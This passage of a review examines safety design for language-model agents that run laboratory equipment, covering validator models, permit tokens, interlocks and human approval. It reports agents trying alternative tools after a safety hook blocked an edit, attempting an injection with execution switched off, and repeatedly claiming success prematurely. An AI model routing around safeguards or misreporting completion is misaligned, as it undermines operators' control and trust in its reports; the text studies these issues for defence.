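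An ablation on 75 procedures removed information that the translating model normally receives: earlier translations, notes on ambiguous phrases, and chemical data such as boiling points. With this information, 93.3% of the procedures passed every check, compared with 85.3% without it, although nearly all the programs were valid XDL in both cases. In one example without the information, the ethanol error recurred in a real system. The program set too high a temperature for boiling a methanol solution under a condenser, but it still passed validation because the simulation modelled what the robot could do, and the robot could reach that temperature.

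Many published procedures can't be translated faithfully because they omit information. The system extracted 717 procedures from ten papers and labelled 427 as executable, 89 as general templates and 201 as incomplete. The researchers checked 39 labels by hand and found about two-thirds correct, so a laboratory couldn't safely rely on the "executable" label alone.

### What happened when the robots ran

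Pagel and colleagues ran six translated syntheses, four on a Chemputer and two on an OT-2. In several of them, the model had to fill in details that the original text left to a chemist's judgement or replace steps that the robot couldn't perform. It turned "dropwise" into a ten-minute transfer. A German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of an oil bath, which the robot couldn't do, so the model lowered the temperature from 65 to 50 °C. Another procedure called for adjusting the pH of a solution. The robot couldn't control pH, so the model estimated a volume and labelled the step as imprecise.

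In one case, the published procedure for a sugar synthesis called for 30 extractions with solvent. The model treated this as a misprint and changed it to three. The robot ran the synthesis, and none of the starting material reacted. Nobody could yet tell whether the published procedure or the translation had caused the failure. A chemist then followed the published procedure closely, and the synthesis failed again. The team concluded that the procedure could not be reproduced without substantial changes.

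The model was probably right about the misprint, and the approximations in the other syntheses were reasonable. But someone approving the program would see "3" without knowing that the source had "30", unless the system flagged the change. An approval screen for this kind of work should list where the program differs from its source, since those are the decisions a chemist would most want to check.

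XDL also lacks some operations that chemists use. The critique agent collected 350 steps that XDL could not express, and the team grouped them into 26 proposed additions, from controlling the rate of heating to automating a common test of a reaction's progress. Because the vocabulary is restricted, people have to extend it before the agent can do something new, which can mean changing several layers of software and sometimes building hardware.

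### Leaving the machine commands to fixed rules

In CLAIRify and the Glasgow system, the model writes the program, but *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the last part of that job to ordinary code. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built it for the Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses chemicals into arrays of vials. A supervisor model talks to the user and delegates to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign vials, add steps such as heating, and put everything into a fixed format. The result is a list of simple steps that add a chemical, set a parameter or transfer a liquid. Ordinary code converts the list into the long file that controls the robot, though models still supply some details, such as a chemical's density.

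The developers found that fixed code could write this file reliably, while having a model write it would cost more and risk mistakes. They were less strict about the steps themselves, putting the robot's limits in written instructions to the models instead of a formal schema. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the models will follow them. Models check the steps before the user sees them, and a person must verify the procedure before it runs.

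The team tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times per experiment. Whenever a model asked a question, an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. The researchers scored how well the steps matched a procedure prepared by the team, and separately measured errors in the amounts:

error = √(mean of (x − r)²) / (r_max − r_min)

Here x is the amount of one chemical in one vial under the generated procedure, and r is the amount in the reference procedure. An error of 0.25 means the typical mistake is a quarter of the range of amounts in the experiment.

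The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, cut the error in amounts by 75% when one agent did all the work and by 83% when several agents shared it. The best version had an average error of about 0.03.

One experiment shows why reasoning helped. The user wanted several concentrations of an additive, ethylene carbonate, and said that the robot would dispense it as a 1% solution. A 500-microlitre mixture with 0.4% additive contains 2 microlitres of pure ethylene carbonate, so the robot needs to dispense 200 microlitres of the solution. The non-reasoning models treated the solution as pure. With that mistake, the robot would dispense only 2 microlitres of solution, giving a hundredth of the intended concentration. The correct and incorrect commands both name the right chemical and a plausible volume, so a check on fields and ranges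 could easily accept either.

Giving the models calculators didn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, an agent needed the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution but entered only "ammonia", so the calculator used the wrong concentration. Agents that used o3-mini throughout rarely called the calculators.

The models also tended to omit steps that the user hadn't mentioned. The generated procedures left out the final cooling to 25 °C about half the time when the request didn't specify it, but almost always included it when the request did. A user who knows this can write better requests, but a beginner may not know that the step is missing.

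The step scores make the system look somewhat worse than it was, because many of the "errors" were adding water in two portions instead of one, which is inefficient but harmless. The error rates are also out of date, since both models are well behind current ones. The kinds of error will probably stay relevant for longer, because a request can be ambiguous for any model.

*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also leaves machine commands to fixed rules. The system, at the Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials, runs biological tests in plates of small wells. A parser model reads a protocol, separates the steps for a person from those for the robot, and extracts volumes, times and temperatures. Fixed rules then expand the robot's steps into commands. "Wash four times" becomes 34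 commands in one example, and reading the plate's absorbance becomes 12. Finally, a validator model compares the original protocol with both the parser's structured output and the commands.

To measure what the rules contributed, the researchers had GPT-5 write the commands directly. This was slower and less accurate than having GPT-5 parse the protocol and leaving the rest to the rules. When it wrote the commands itself, GPT-5 made mistakes in pipette tip handling, coordinates and the order of steps. With the rules, nearly all the errors came from the parser.

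The expansion also helps with approval. A biologist can judge whether a plate needs four washes but would struggle to find one wrong coordinate among 34 commands. Engineers can test the expansion rules separately, and if the rules are reliable, the biologist can approve the short version.

### Models that check other models

Several of these systems rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Choi and colleagues tested this most directly by pairing seven parsers with three validators. They ran each of the 21 pairs on 30 protocols for ELISA, a common laboratory test that uses antibodies to detect a substance. When the validator rejected a translation, the parser received an explanation and tried again, up to three attempts in total.

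Two of the validators, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, produced almost no improvement with any parser, because they approved translations too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better:

| Parser | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | about 0.4 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35–0.4 |
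| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.069 | about 0.13 |

The last row shows that Claude eventually approved about 40% of GPT-4.1-nano's translations, even though their average accuracy across all the protocols was only about 0.13. If both figures give each protocol equal weight, the approved translations can't have averaged more than 0.13 / 0.4, or about one-third. So even the best validator in the test approved some very poor translations. A laboratory would have no reason to use such a weak parser, but the result shows that a validator's approval doesn't prove a translation is correct.

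The researchers argue that a validator should be a different model from the parser, because a model may repeat its own errors when checking its work. Their data support this only weakly, since GPT-5 didn't improve Llama's translations either, even though the two models come from different companies. The researchers conclude that the validator's ability to find errors matters more than whether it differs from the parser. Because only one of the three validators worked, the experiment can't show what gave it that ability.

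The results also depend on how the check is set up. AutoLabs compared specific questions, such as whether the units were consistent, with an open-ended review of the whole procedure. The specific questions made the steps more accurate. The open-ended review, which used a reasoning model, reduced errors in the amounts by 37% in the simplest non-reasoning version and by more than half in the others, but it also added unnecessary steps. A laboratory could reasonably use both checks.

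Fluent writing can mislead a model used as a judge. Bran and colleagues had four chemists and a GPT-4 evaluator compare ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 without tools. The chemists preferred ChemCrow for its accuracy, while the evaluator preferred plain GPT-4, whose answers were more fluent and looked more complete. That evaluator is several generations old, but the Korean results show that newer models can also approve bad work.

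People also missed errors. Panapitiya and colleagues asked an engineer who knew the Big Kahuna well to work with AutoLabs and correct its errors. The procedures improved in most of the experiments, but the engineer overlooked missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. One expert is too few to estimate how often experts miss errors. Three data scientists and software engineers also tried the system, and on the simpler experiments their procedures were less accurate than the fully automatic ones. They were told to answer the agent's questions without correcting its mistakes, so their results reflect unclear answers more than poor reviewing.

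### From a simulated reactor to a real one

Atomic layer deposition grows thin films by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn. Each reaction stops by itself once the surface is full, so each cycle adds a very thin layer. A cycle has four timed stages: a dose of the first chemical, a purge to clear the chamber, a dose of the second chemical and another purge. A dose that is too short makes the film grow too slowly, and one that is too long wastes time and chemicals.

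The tool-call tests that Yanguas-Gil reviews, described earlier, compared each model's output with the correct call, so the reactor didn't need to run. When the models had to work out the process themselves, the weakest, GPT-3.5, scored only 0.39. Models did worse on processes that rarely appear in the literature and on counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidizing chemical to grow a pure metal. A laboratory should be especially careful about letting an agent choose the chemicals in these cases.

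In a separate set of tests, agents had to find the shortest doses that would still fill the surface in a simulated reactor. The simulation covered five processes and added realistic noise to its measurements. The agents almost always reported success, and their films did grow at close to the maximum rate. But across ten runs from the same starting point, they chose considerably different dose times and took different routes to find them. Someone who read only the final messages could easily miss that some runs had settled on longer doses than necessary.

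An agent can be moved from simulation to hardware with very little change. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025), an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote recipes as tables and sent them to a simulated reactor. The laboratory's physical reactors accept the same tables, so the researchers describe switching to real experiments as "trivial". This is good engineering, but a recipe that was harmless in simulation could open real valves if the destination address were changed. Limits therefore need to be in the reactor's own controller, so that they apply no matter what sends the recipe.

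The agent in that study also received its results indirectly, through software that turned the simulation's data into a fixed description and a smaller model that shortened it. The agent could request the complete data, but by default it planned its next experiment from the summary.

### Accident rates and the value of review

The main demonstrations of Coscientist, ChemCrow, the Glasgow system, AutoLabs and the Korean system add up to about 16 different experiments on physical equipment. They show that an agent can turn a request in ordinary language into a real chemical or measurement, but they provide very little evidence about how often accidents happen. Even if all 16 had gone safely, and each had the same independent chance of an accident, that chance could still be as high as 17%, because a system that dangerous would get through 16 experiments without an accident about one time in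 twenty. Showing with the same confidence that accidents happen less than once in a thousand experiments would take about 3,000 experiments without one.

The choice of experiments also makes the systems look more dependable than they would be in daily use. In AutoLabs, only the two simplest experiments, which mixed calibration samples and electrolyte solutions, ran on the physical robot. The three chemical syntheses ran only in the robot's simulation mode, in which its arms don't move. Choi and colleagues report only demonstrations that passed validation at the first attempt. Both choices are sensible in a first demonstration.

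A run can also finish without trouble and still give a doubtful result. In one demonstration, the Korean robot measured protein in five diluted serum samples by how much light they absorbed. All five readings fell between those of the reference solutions at 10 and 15 micrograms per millilitre, yet the paper reports concentrations of 2.2 to 4.5. Either the calculation contains an error or the paper leaves out a step. The validator that approved the commands had checked the translation of the protocol, not the final calculation.

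These studies also can't establish how much human review helps. ChemCrow prompts for permission before a synthesis, and AutoLabs requires a person to verify the procedure, but neither study compared accidents with and without that step. Measuring the effect of review would require many more runs, or an experiment in which researchers insert errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Some newer laboratory agents require a digital permit for each command, so a command that a reviewer overlooked must still pass a fixed check.

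### The work that "autonomous" leaves out

Most of these systems depend on people for physical work. In Coscientist's coupling experiments, people moved the plates by hand, though Boiko and colleagues say that no human made decisions. In a simpler test, identifying coloured liquids by light absorption, Coscientist also needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light. AutoLabs asks the user to choose equipment options such as pipette tip size. Pagel and colleagues list the purification of unknown mixtures, automated analysis and the availability of reagents among the remaining obstacles to full autonomy.

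The Korean system divides the labour most explicitly, because its parser labels every step either "manual" or "instrument". In the ELISA example, a person dilutes the antibodies, coats the plate, prepares the standards and fills the reservoirs. The robot then dispenses, washes, incubates and measures. The labels are also a safeguard, since the rules that generate commands act only on the instrument steps.

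But the software has to run as though the person did the manual steps correctly. In that example, reservoir 2 should hold an antibody and reservoir 5 an acid that stops the reaction. If someone swaps them, every command will still be valid, and the robot will add acid to the wells instead of antibody. Barcodes on the reservoirs could catch some of these mistakes, if the person puts the right liquid in each container.

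## Laboratory agents whose every command needs a permit

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent at Duke University that writes control programs for an experiment on trapped ions. A program can reach the equipment only with an authorization token, a digital permit for that program's exact contents. Software issues the token after simulating the program, or a person issues it by hand.

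An ion is a charged atom. Electric fields hold it in a vacuum chamber while lasers cool it, change its state and make it glow so that a detector can read that state. The equipment drifts, so physicists must recalibrate it constantly. The Duke experiment runs on ARTIQ, an open-source control system that times its devices to the nanosecond. Riesebos and Brown (2022) report more than 200 ARTIQ systems in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*. A safety layer for ARTIQ could therefore be useful well beyond Duke.

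Unlike the schema gates described earlier, the Duke filter lets the agent write new Python programs and then works out what each would do to the devices.

### One script from draft to log

Suppose the agent wants to test how an ion responds to stronger and stronger laser pulses. In simplified form, with invented numbers, its script might contain:

```
for i in range(5):
    laser.set(frequency=200*MHz, amplitude=0.3 + 0.1*i)
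    laser.pulse(50*us)
```

The agent submits the script as an MCP tool call to the safety filter, the only program it can connect to. The filter first checks the script's syntax for forbidden constructs, such as calls that would run commands on the laboratory's computer, and rejects the script if it finds one. Wang and colleagues treat this step as a screen for recognizable misuse, not a guarantee against all misuse.

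Next, the filter runs the script on a separate computer in a simulator called dax.sim, which Riesebos and Brown built for testing software. The simulator replaces each device's driver with a simplified model that accepts the same commands. When the script sets the laser's amplitude, the model records the value and the time instead of sending a signal. In their tests, programs ran 6.9 times faster on average in the simulator than on the real hardware, and the simulator tracked their timing with an average accuracy of 97.9% when suitably configured. It reproduces commands and signals but not physics, so it can't predict what the laser does to the ion.

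The simulation lists every operation the script would perform, and the filter compares each one with the limits the operator set for that device. Here the amplitudes are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the limit is 0.65, the filter blocks the whole script because of the last pulse, although 0.7 appears nowhere in the code. Nothing the agent says about the script affects this decision, but the agent can shorten the loop to four passes and resubmit.

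The new script passes, and the filter issues a token for that one call with those exact contents. If the agent then changed 200 MHz to 201 MHz, the token would no longer be valid. The agent also can't use the token twice, use it for a different tool, or use it for two calls at once. The filter stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved script's text, so that it can issue a new token for an identical script without repeating the simulation.

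Finally, the filter forwards the call, ARTIQ runs the script on the hardware, and the data and any error messages go back to the agent. The software records every call and every decision in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. The agent worked across many sessions and relied on its own notes to remember earlier ones, so the laboratory needed a record that didn't depend on those notes.

### When a call goes to a person

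A person has to issue the token in four situations:

- The operation could do irreversible harm. Turning off the trap's radio-frequency field, for example, releases every ion, and the operators have to load new ones.
- The script uses a device or function for which the operator has set no limits. The operator can add limits or approve that call alone.
- The simulation can't reach a verdict, perhaps because the computer it runs on is down.
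- The instrument isn't part of ARTIQ, so the simulator has no model of it.

Tokens from the automatic check work only once, which causes little delay because the filter can quickly issue another. A person's time is scarcer, so a human-issued token can carry a quota that allows repeated use. It stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it or the agent uses up the quota. In one of the Duke experiments, the agent had to measure an ion, adjust a waveform generator outside ARTIQ and measure again, many times over. Without a quota, an operator would have had to sit through the whole process to approve each adjustment. But with a quota, one decision covers runs that may happen after conditions in the laboratory have changed. A large quota comes close to approving a whole series of runs, which other laboratories do deliberately.

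The team keeps two pieces of equipment out of the agent's control. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where the oxygen reacts with a calcium ion to make the molecule under study. The simulator can detect commands to this valve, and the filter denies all of them. The other is the oven that supplies calcium atoms. Its power supply has a separate connection that bypasses ARTIQ, so the filter could not block a command to it, and the team gave the agent no way to send one. The oven's protection is simpler and would survive a fault in the filter, but it would fail if someone later connected the power supply to something the agent can reach.

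### Why a simulation can't follow a measurement

In some experiments, the next step depends on a measurement taken a few microseconds earlier. A script might count the photons from an ion and raise the laser power only if the ion is bright. The simulator has no ion to measure, so it always returns a count of zero. The simulated script therefore treats the ion as dark, and the higher laser power never appears in the list of operations.

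The same problem would affect the script described earlier that read a thermometer, added 30 and sent the sum to a hotplate. If a simulated thermometer always read 20 °C, the filter would be checking a harmless 50 °C, whatever the real thermometer would read.

Simulating every possible outcome soon becomes impractical. With two outcomes per measurement, a script with 20 measurements can have more than a million (2²⁰) paths. If the script repeats a step until a measurement succeeds, nobody can say in advance how many paths there are or whether the script will stop.

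Wang and colleagues therefore guarantee the automatic check only for scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements, and the syntax check rejects scripts it recognizes as breaking this rule. The agent can still use the data from one run to write the next script, which gets its own simulation. But it can't write programs that correct an ion's state in real time, as many quantum computing experiments require.

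### What the agent built and where it got stuck

The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build a set of calibration programs in five stages. Operators started each stage with a short request, such as "Use the 729 nm laser to cool the ion's axial motion."

| Stage | Purpose | Operators' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with laser light | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the exact laser frequency that changes the calcium ion's state | None |
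| Sideband cooling | Remove nearly all the remaining motion along the trap | Collect more data, fit whole peaks, shorten the sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Find how long a pulse must last to switch the ion's state | None |
| Ramsey measurement | Measure how long the ion keeps its quantum state | None |

In the early stages, the operators also gave the agent facts about the equipment, including the laser alignment and magnetic field strength. With that help, the agent cooled both modes of motion along the trap close to the lowest energy that quantum mechanics allows. When the operators asked for a faster method, it rewrote the sideband cooling and cut the time from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

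A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply, which spoiled the ion's quantum state after about 180 microseconds. The agent used a coil to generate an opposing field, and tuned the field's overall strength and a single time delay. This helped only at first. The noise contains several frequencies, and the coil and amplifier shift each one differently, so no single delay can cancel them all. The agent kept adjusting the same two settings and repeatedly declared that it had finished. The operators had to redirect it several times. The final version corrected each frequency separately and preserved the state for about 1.5 milliseconds.

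The researchers later asked the same model each of the technical questions separately, in fresh sessions, and it answered them correctly. They conclude that the agent had the knowledge but failed to notice that its approach had stopped making progress. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one campaign, and a well-posed question already contains much of the answer. As they acknowledge, the test couldn't measure whether the model can reframe a problem without being prompted.

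The filter could not have helped here, because it would approve any scan that stayed within the limits, even a pointless one.

### The filter's record

The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. If these were a random sample of routine work, the true rate of false rejections would probably be below 0.5%. But the scripts covered the same kinds of cooling, spectroscopy and pulse experiments that the team had designed the filter for. The result shows that the filter rarely interrupts routine calibration, but a legitimate experiment with real-time feedback would not pass the automatic check.

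The filter also refused every intended action beyond a configured limit, even when a loop built up the value gradually. A campaign of 1,932 scripts revealed gaps in its protection, which the team plans to narrow. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes or picks up bad instructions from a log file, not for a determined attacker.

No language model takes part in the automatic decision, so engineers can trace each refusal to a particular operation and limit. This also avoids the weakness of the validator models in the Korean experiments, which approved many bad translations.

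The team ran the campaign on a second ARTIQ system at the University of Maryland, using the real control hardware but no trapped ions. The test therefore shows that the filter can move to another ARTIQ laboratory, but not that the agent can calibrate an experiment there. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, the Maryland laboratory's own summary, incorrectly describes both sites as live trapped-ion experiments. A long unattended run, which the team has not yet done, would give a better idea of how often an agent's ordinary mistakes reach the filter.

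### Lightfall and protection below the agent

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides responsibility very differently. Lightfall is control software for beamlines, the stations at a synchrotron where scientists direct intense X-rays at their samples. It has been in testing since early 2026 at a beamline of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California. Its built-in agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, operates the beamline through the same interface that the on-screen buttons use.

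The agent's permissions depend on who has logged in. In a staff member's session it can move devices and abort experiments, but in an ordinary user's session it can't. Before a high-stakes action, Lightfall shows the operator a yes-or-no question in the chat. These actions include motor moves beyond a set distance and disruptive changes to a running experiment, such as aborting and resetting it. A logbook records every tool call, with its parameters and the name of the person logged in.

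Pandolfi and colleagues write that these controls "are not a primary safety mechanism". Lower layers protect against damage and injury. The motor controllers enforce limits on movement, and independent hardware guards against radiation and controls access to the enclosures. These layers block an unsafe command whether it comes from the agent, a scientist or another program.

Lightfall builds the agent's list of tools automatically, so the agent can use a new device as soon as someone registers it, subject to the user's permissions, while the Duke filter is designed to block a new device until an operator has set limits for it or approved the call. Lightfall's approach is more convenient, but it relies more on the device's own controller from the first day.

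In one recorded session, the agent made a mistake that neither a yes-or-no question nor a motor limit would reliably catch. A scientist asked it to build a control panel for moving samples between two chambers. The agent matched the scientist's names for the motors to the registered devices. It flagged one doubtful match, but it also assigned the "LL Z" control to the wrong device without flagging it. The scientist noticed and corrected both. Without the correction to "LL Z", someone using that control would have moved a different part of the machine, and the logbook would have recorded an ordinary move by a person.

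Later in that session, a safety hook stopped the agent from editing a label. The agent then tried two other tools that could have made the same change, and the hooks blocked those too. It then stopped and asked the scientist what to do. The model may not have been trying to evade the hooks, but a laboratory that wants to block an action has to block it in every tool that can perform it.

The evidence for Lightfall comes mostly from demonstrations. Pandolfi and colleagues collected 10 to 20 requests for panel designs, with a developer present to step in. They did not measure how carefully scientists answer the yes-or-no questions, and they acknowledge that they have no tested policy for when the agent may act unattended.

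Another beamline at the same facility gives the agent less freedom. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) describes an agent that can only combine predefined operations, and the user reviews the whole plan before it runs. The agent builds on a framework from *Osprey* (2025), which makes human review of plans optional. It looks up physical constants in a reference database, and when a user asked for a scan of manganese at 25 keV, it proposed the correct energy, about 6.5 keV. The beamline's upper limit of 12 keV would also have stopped the original request, but not a mistaken request for 7.1 keV, which suits iron, so the lookup can catch errors that the limits miss.

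### Interlocks that don't depend on the agent

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents a dangerous action regardless of what command the machine receives, such as a switch that shuts off an X-ray beam when someone opens the door. Unlike a simulation, an interlock doesn't have to predict anything. If a script raises the power in response to a measurement, a limit in the power supply still applies when the command arrives.

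In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), Du, Yin and colleagues at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, recommend treating an agent as a fallible operator, not as a safety controller. They advise putting limits on movement, speed and exposure in the equipment's firmware or control software whenever possible. They also suggest a gateway between the agent and the control system that lets the agent read values but change them only on the channels a particular job needs. Because the gateway is separate from the agent's software, changing the agent's code can't remove the restriction.

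The Department of Energy's guidance *AI Security and Safety* similarly tells American research teams to keep interlocks and emergency stops where the AI system can't alter them. It also requires a person's approval before an agent controls equipment, and warns against relying on an approval button that doesn't show the exact action and its parameters. An approval question in a chat, like Lightfall's, needs to show those details too.

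Du and colleagues describe BAIT MCP, a tool server that moves devices as soon as it receives a call. Its developers left approval to the harness so that operators would see one consistent policy. If a laboratory connects a harness with no approval step, the agent will move equipment without anyone reviewing the command.

An agent may also not notice that an interlock has blocked its command. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, gave an agent control of a machine that coats glass with very thin layers of metal and carbon. The machine acknowledged each command on receipt. If an interlock then blocked the command, the refusal appeared only in a separate event log, so the agent had to check the machine's state after every command to find out what had happened. An abort took about 30 seconds to shut everything down, so the machine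 was not yet safe when the abort command returned.

### What the person who writes the limits must know

The Duke design requires the most work from its operators. They have to set limits on each device's frequency, amplitude or voltage, and the filter can't check whether those limits are right. They also have to account for combinations of settings. Suppose three laser beams each have a limit of 40 milliwatts but all pass through a component that can withstand only 100. The total can reach 120 while every beam stays within its own limit, so operators have to set a separate limit on the total. When they tighten a limit, they must also cancel the stored approvals it affects, because the filter doesn't do this itself.

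Lightfall relies more on limits that engineers have already built into the equipment. Reusing these limits saves work, and they also protect against human mistakes. But a limit that applies to everyone has to allow every legitimate experiment, so it will often be wide. For example, it can keep a motor within its range of travel and still let this week's sample, which is taller than usual, hit the detector.

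Beamline staff also have to choose how long a move must be before Lightfall requires confirmation. Distance is only a rough guide to danger, since a one-millimetre move beside a detector may do more harm than a 50-millimetre move in open space. A low threshold would catch more dangerous moves but add to approval fatigue.

Other laboratories write separate limits for each sample or device. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Stanford that measures the electrical properties of ultracold devices a few atoms thick. The agent receives a "device card" and a "rig card" with the safety limits of the device and the measuring equipment. For each session, the operator decides whether the agent's code runs immediately or waits for a person to run it. In one session, the agent raised a concern about current leaking through part of the device, and the experiment waited 11.4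 hours for the operator's decision. The delay was probably better than ruining the device, but a laboratory that wants agents to work overnight needs someone on call to make such decisions.

Stating a limit on a card informs the agent, but enforcing the limit takes software that the agent can't change. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026), all commands to the hardware go through a fixed script that contains the limits on voltage, sweep rate, magnetic field and temperature, and the agent may not modify it. This needs no simulator or token system, so a small laboratory could adopt it quickly.

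Even correct limits can't ensure a good experiment. In the system Penkov and colleagues describe, the agent's access key determines which kinds of command it may send, and the same interlocks apply to it as to human operators. The system uses neither a simulation nor a token for each operation. The agent's first complete coating recipe passed every check but produced layers about 20% too thick, because the laboratory's recorded rate for carbon was out of date. After receiving measurements of the finished coatings, the agent came within 2.3% of the target on its next attempt and within 0.8% on the one after that. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, which is a reason for caution, though the paper reports the software's defects in detail.

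Several of that laboratory's rules exist only as written policy that the operator has to apply. These include limits on how fast the power may rise and a requirement for human permission before using new materials. In one run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed every step on an empty holder without raising an alarm because it had no way to detect the glass. A sensor on the holder would let an interlock catch that mistake.

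## Laboratory agents that work within limits approved in advance

A laboratory can set campaign limits, which a researcher approves once for a whole series of experiments, instead of checking each script separately as the Duke filter does. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that works within such limits.

The agent uses a liquid chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. This instrument separates the compounds in a tiny amount of a mixture and identifies them by their mass and the light they absorb. People prepare the samples. The agent chooses which one to measure next, interprets the data and decides whether to repeat a failed measurement.

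### One approval and one switch

Before a campaign, someone registers the plate of samples, recording what each well contains. The agent then drafts the limits, and a card in the chat shows them to the researcher:

- the objective, in words
- the wells the agent may measure
- the method, meaning the instrument's settings
- the injection volume, meaning how much of each sample the instrument takes
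- the budget, meaning the maximum number of injections

Software tests the method against the instrument's requirements before the card appears. Nothing in the campaign can run until the researcher clicks Approve. If they click Deny, the agent can revise the draft and ask again. The researcher must also turn on a separate switch labelled "Agent execution". After that, individual runs don't need separate approval.

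The researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. Besides covering the campaign, the switch lets the agent register plates and submit single injections directly, which isn't stated on the card.

Software can enforce the last four limits on the card but not the objective, because no fixed check can determine whether measuring a particular well helps to answer the researcher's question. The agent also writes the objective from its reading of the researcher's message, so a researcher who checks only the numbers could approve a campaign that answers the wrong question.

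### From a proposal to an injection

A proposed run has to get past four sets of checks:

1. The researcher must have approved the campaign and enabled execution.
2. The agent's own server checks the campaign limits. The campaign must be active, the well must be on the approved list and not already queued, some budget must remain, and the method must match the approved one. The server also blocks a call that the agent keeps repeating.
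3. The laboratory's record system checks that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user may access.
4. A program on the instrument's computer checks the machine itself. Only one session can claim the instrument at a time, the queue holds at most 20 runs, and the method must be on a list of approved ones.

When a measurement finishes, another program puts the data file in the agent's workspace and sends a message that starts the agent's next turn. Ordinary software extracts the peaks. The agent interprets them, records the result and picks another well. Each turn starts from saved records, so the campaign can continue after a restart.

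### The physical campaign

Liu and colleagues tested the system on reactions that turn p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a dye. The plate had 28 wells: six oxidants at four strengths each, plus four controls. Before the agent took its first measurement, people pipetted the chemicals, left the reactions for 16 hours, stopped them and filtered every well by hand. According to an appendix, the agent proposed the conditions, but according to the limitations section, humans designed the plate.

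The campaign produced usable data from 26 wells. The agent found that potassium permanganate at the highest strength worked best, with a yield of about 30% of the theoretical maximum. Its ranking of the oxidants matched one from a scripted analysis, and organic chemists confirmed its reading of the spectra. The middle of the ranking is less certain because some of those oxidants were too close to rank in later checks.

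In the main campaign chat, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Most of these were traffic problems. The agent never requested an unapproved method, a well outside the list or an injection beyond its budget, so the campaign did not test those checks. Sending deliberately bad requests, as the Duke team did with its filter, would be an easy way to test them.

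The refusal with execution switched off is more informative, because an instruction to wait for permission might not have stopped the agent. The agent still tried to submit an injection, and the software blocked it. The agent then posted the request in the project room for the researcher to review.

For one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes, no researcher sent a message, and the agent submitted 13 wells. If each run had needed approval, someone would have had to answer a prompt about every 39 minutes. Many automated laboratories want to avoid this, though people often remain on call. At Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots make and test new materials overnight, a jam or a spill sends an alert to a sleeping graduate student, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

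Leaving the agent alone had a small drawback, because the campaign ended without usable data from two wells. After the last injection, the researcher asked for both to go back in the queue. The instrument's computer rejected one because somebody was using the machine directly, and the log has no record of another injection for the other.

### Replaying the plate with fewer injections

Since the physical campaign measured every well, it couldn't show whether the agent makes good choices when it can measure only a few. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the instrument with a simulator, which returned the file the real instrument had recorded earlier for each well the agent selected. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections, all using Claude Opus 5. A campaign succeeded if the agent identified the best well on the plate.

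| Budget | Successful campaigns | Chance that random selection includes the best well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 of 8 | 57% to 100% |

The agent typically reached the best of the 28 wells at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of (28 + 1) / 2 = 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, this would save nearly two hours of instrument time. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for budgets of 8 to 24.

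Random order is a weak baseline, however, because no chemist would work that way. Each row of the plate held one oxidant, with strengths rising from left to right, and the prompt told the agent so. The best well was the strongest in its row, so someone who measured the highest strength of each oxidant first would have reached it within six injections. The control well, which the agent also had to measure, would bring the total to seven at most, about the same as the agent's. This rule is easier to choose after seeing the answer, but starting with the most oxidant is a reasonable approach. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random selection isn't a fair baseline, and they leave better comparisons to future work.

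Tests against stronger baselines have had mixed results. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compared an agent with Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The task was to mix liquids to match a target colour. The agent needed 52% fewer attempts for one target and 32% fewer for another. It matched a third within 11 attempts, while Bayesian optimization failed to match it in 48.

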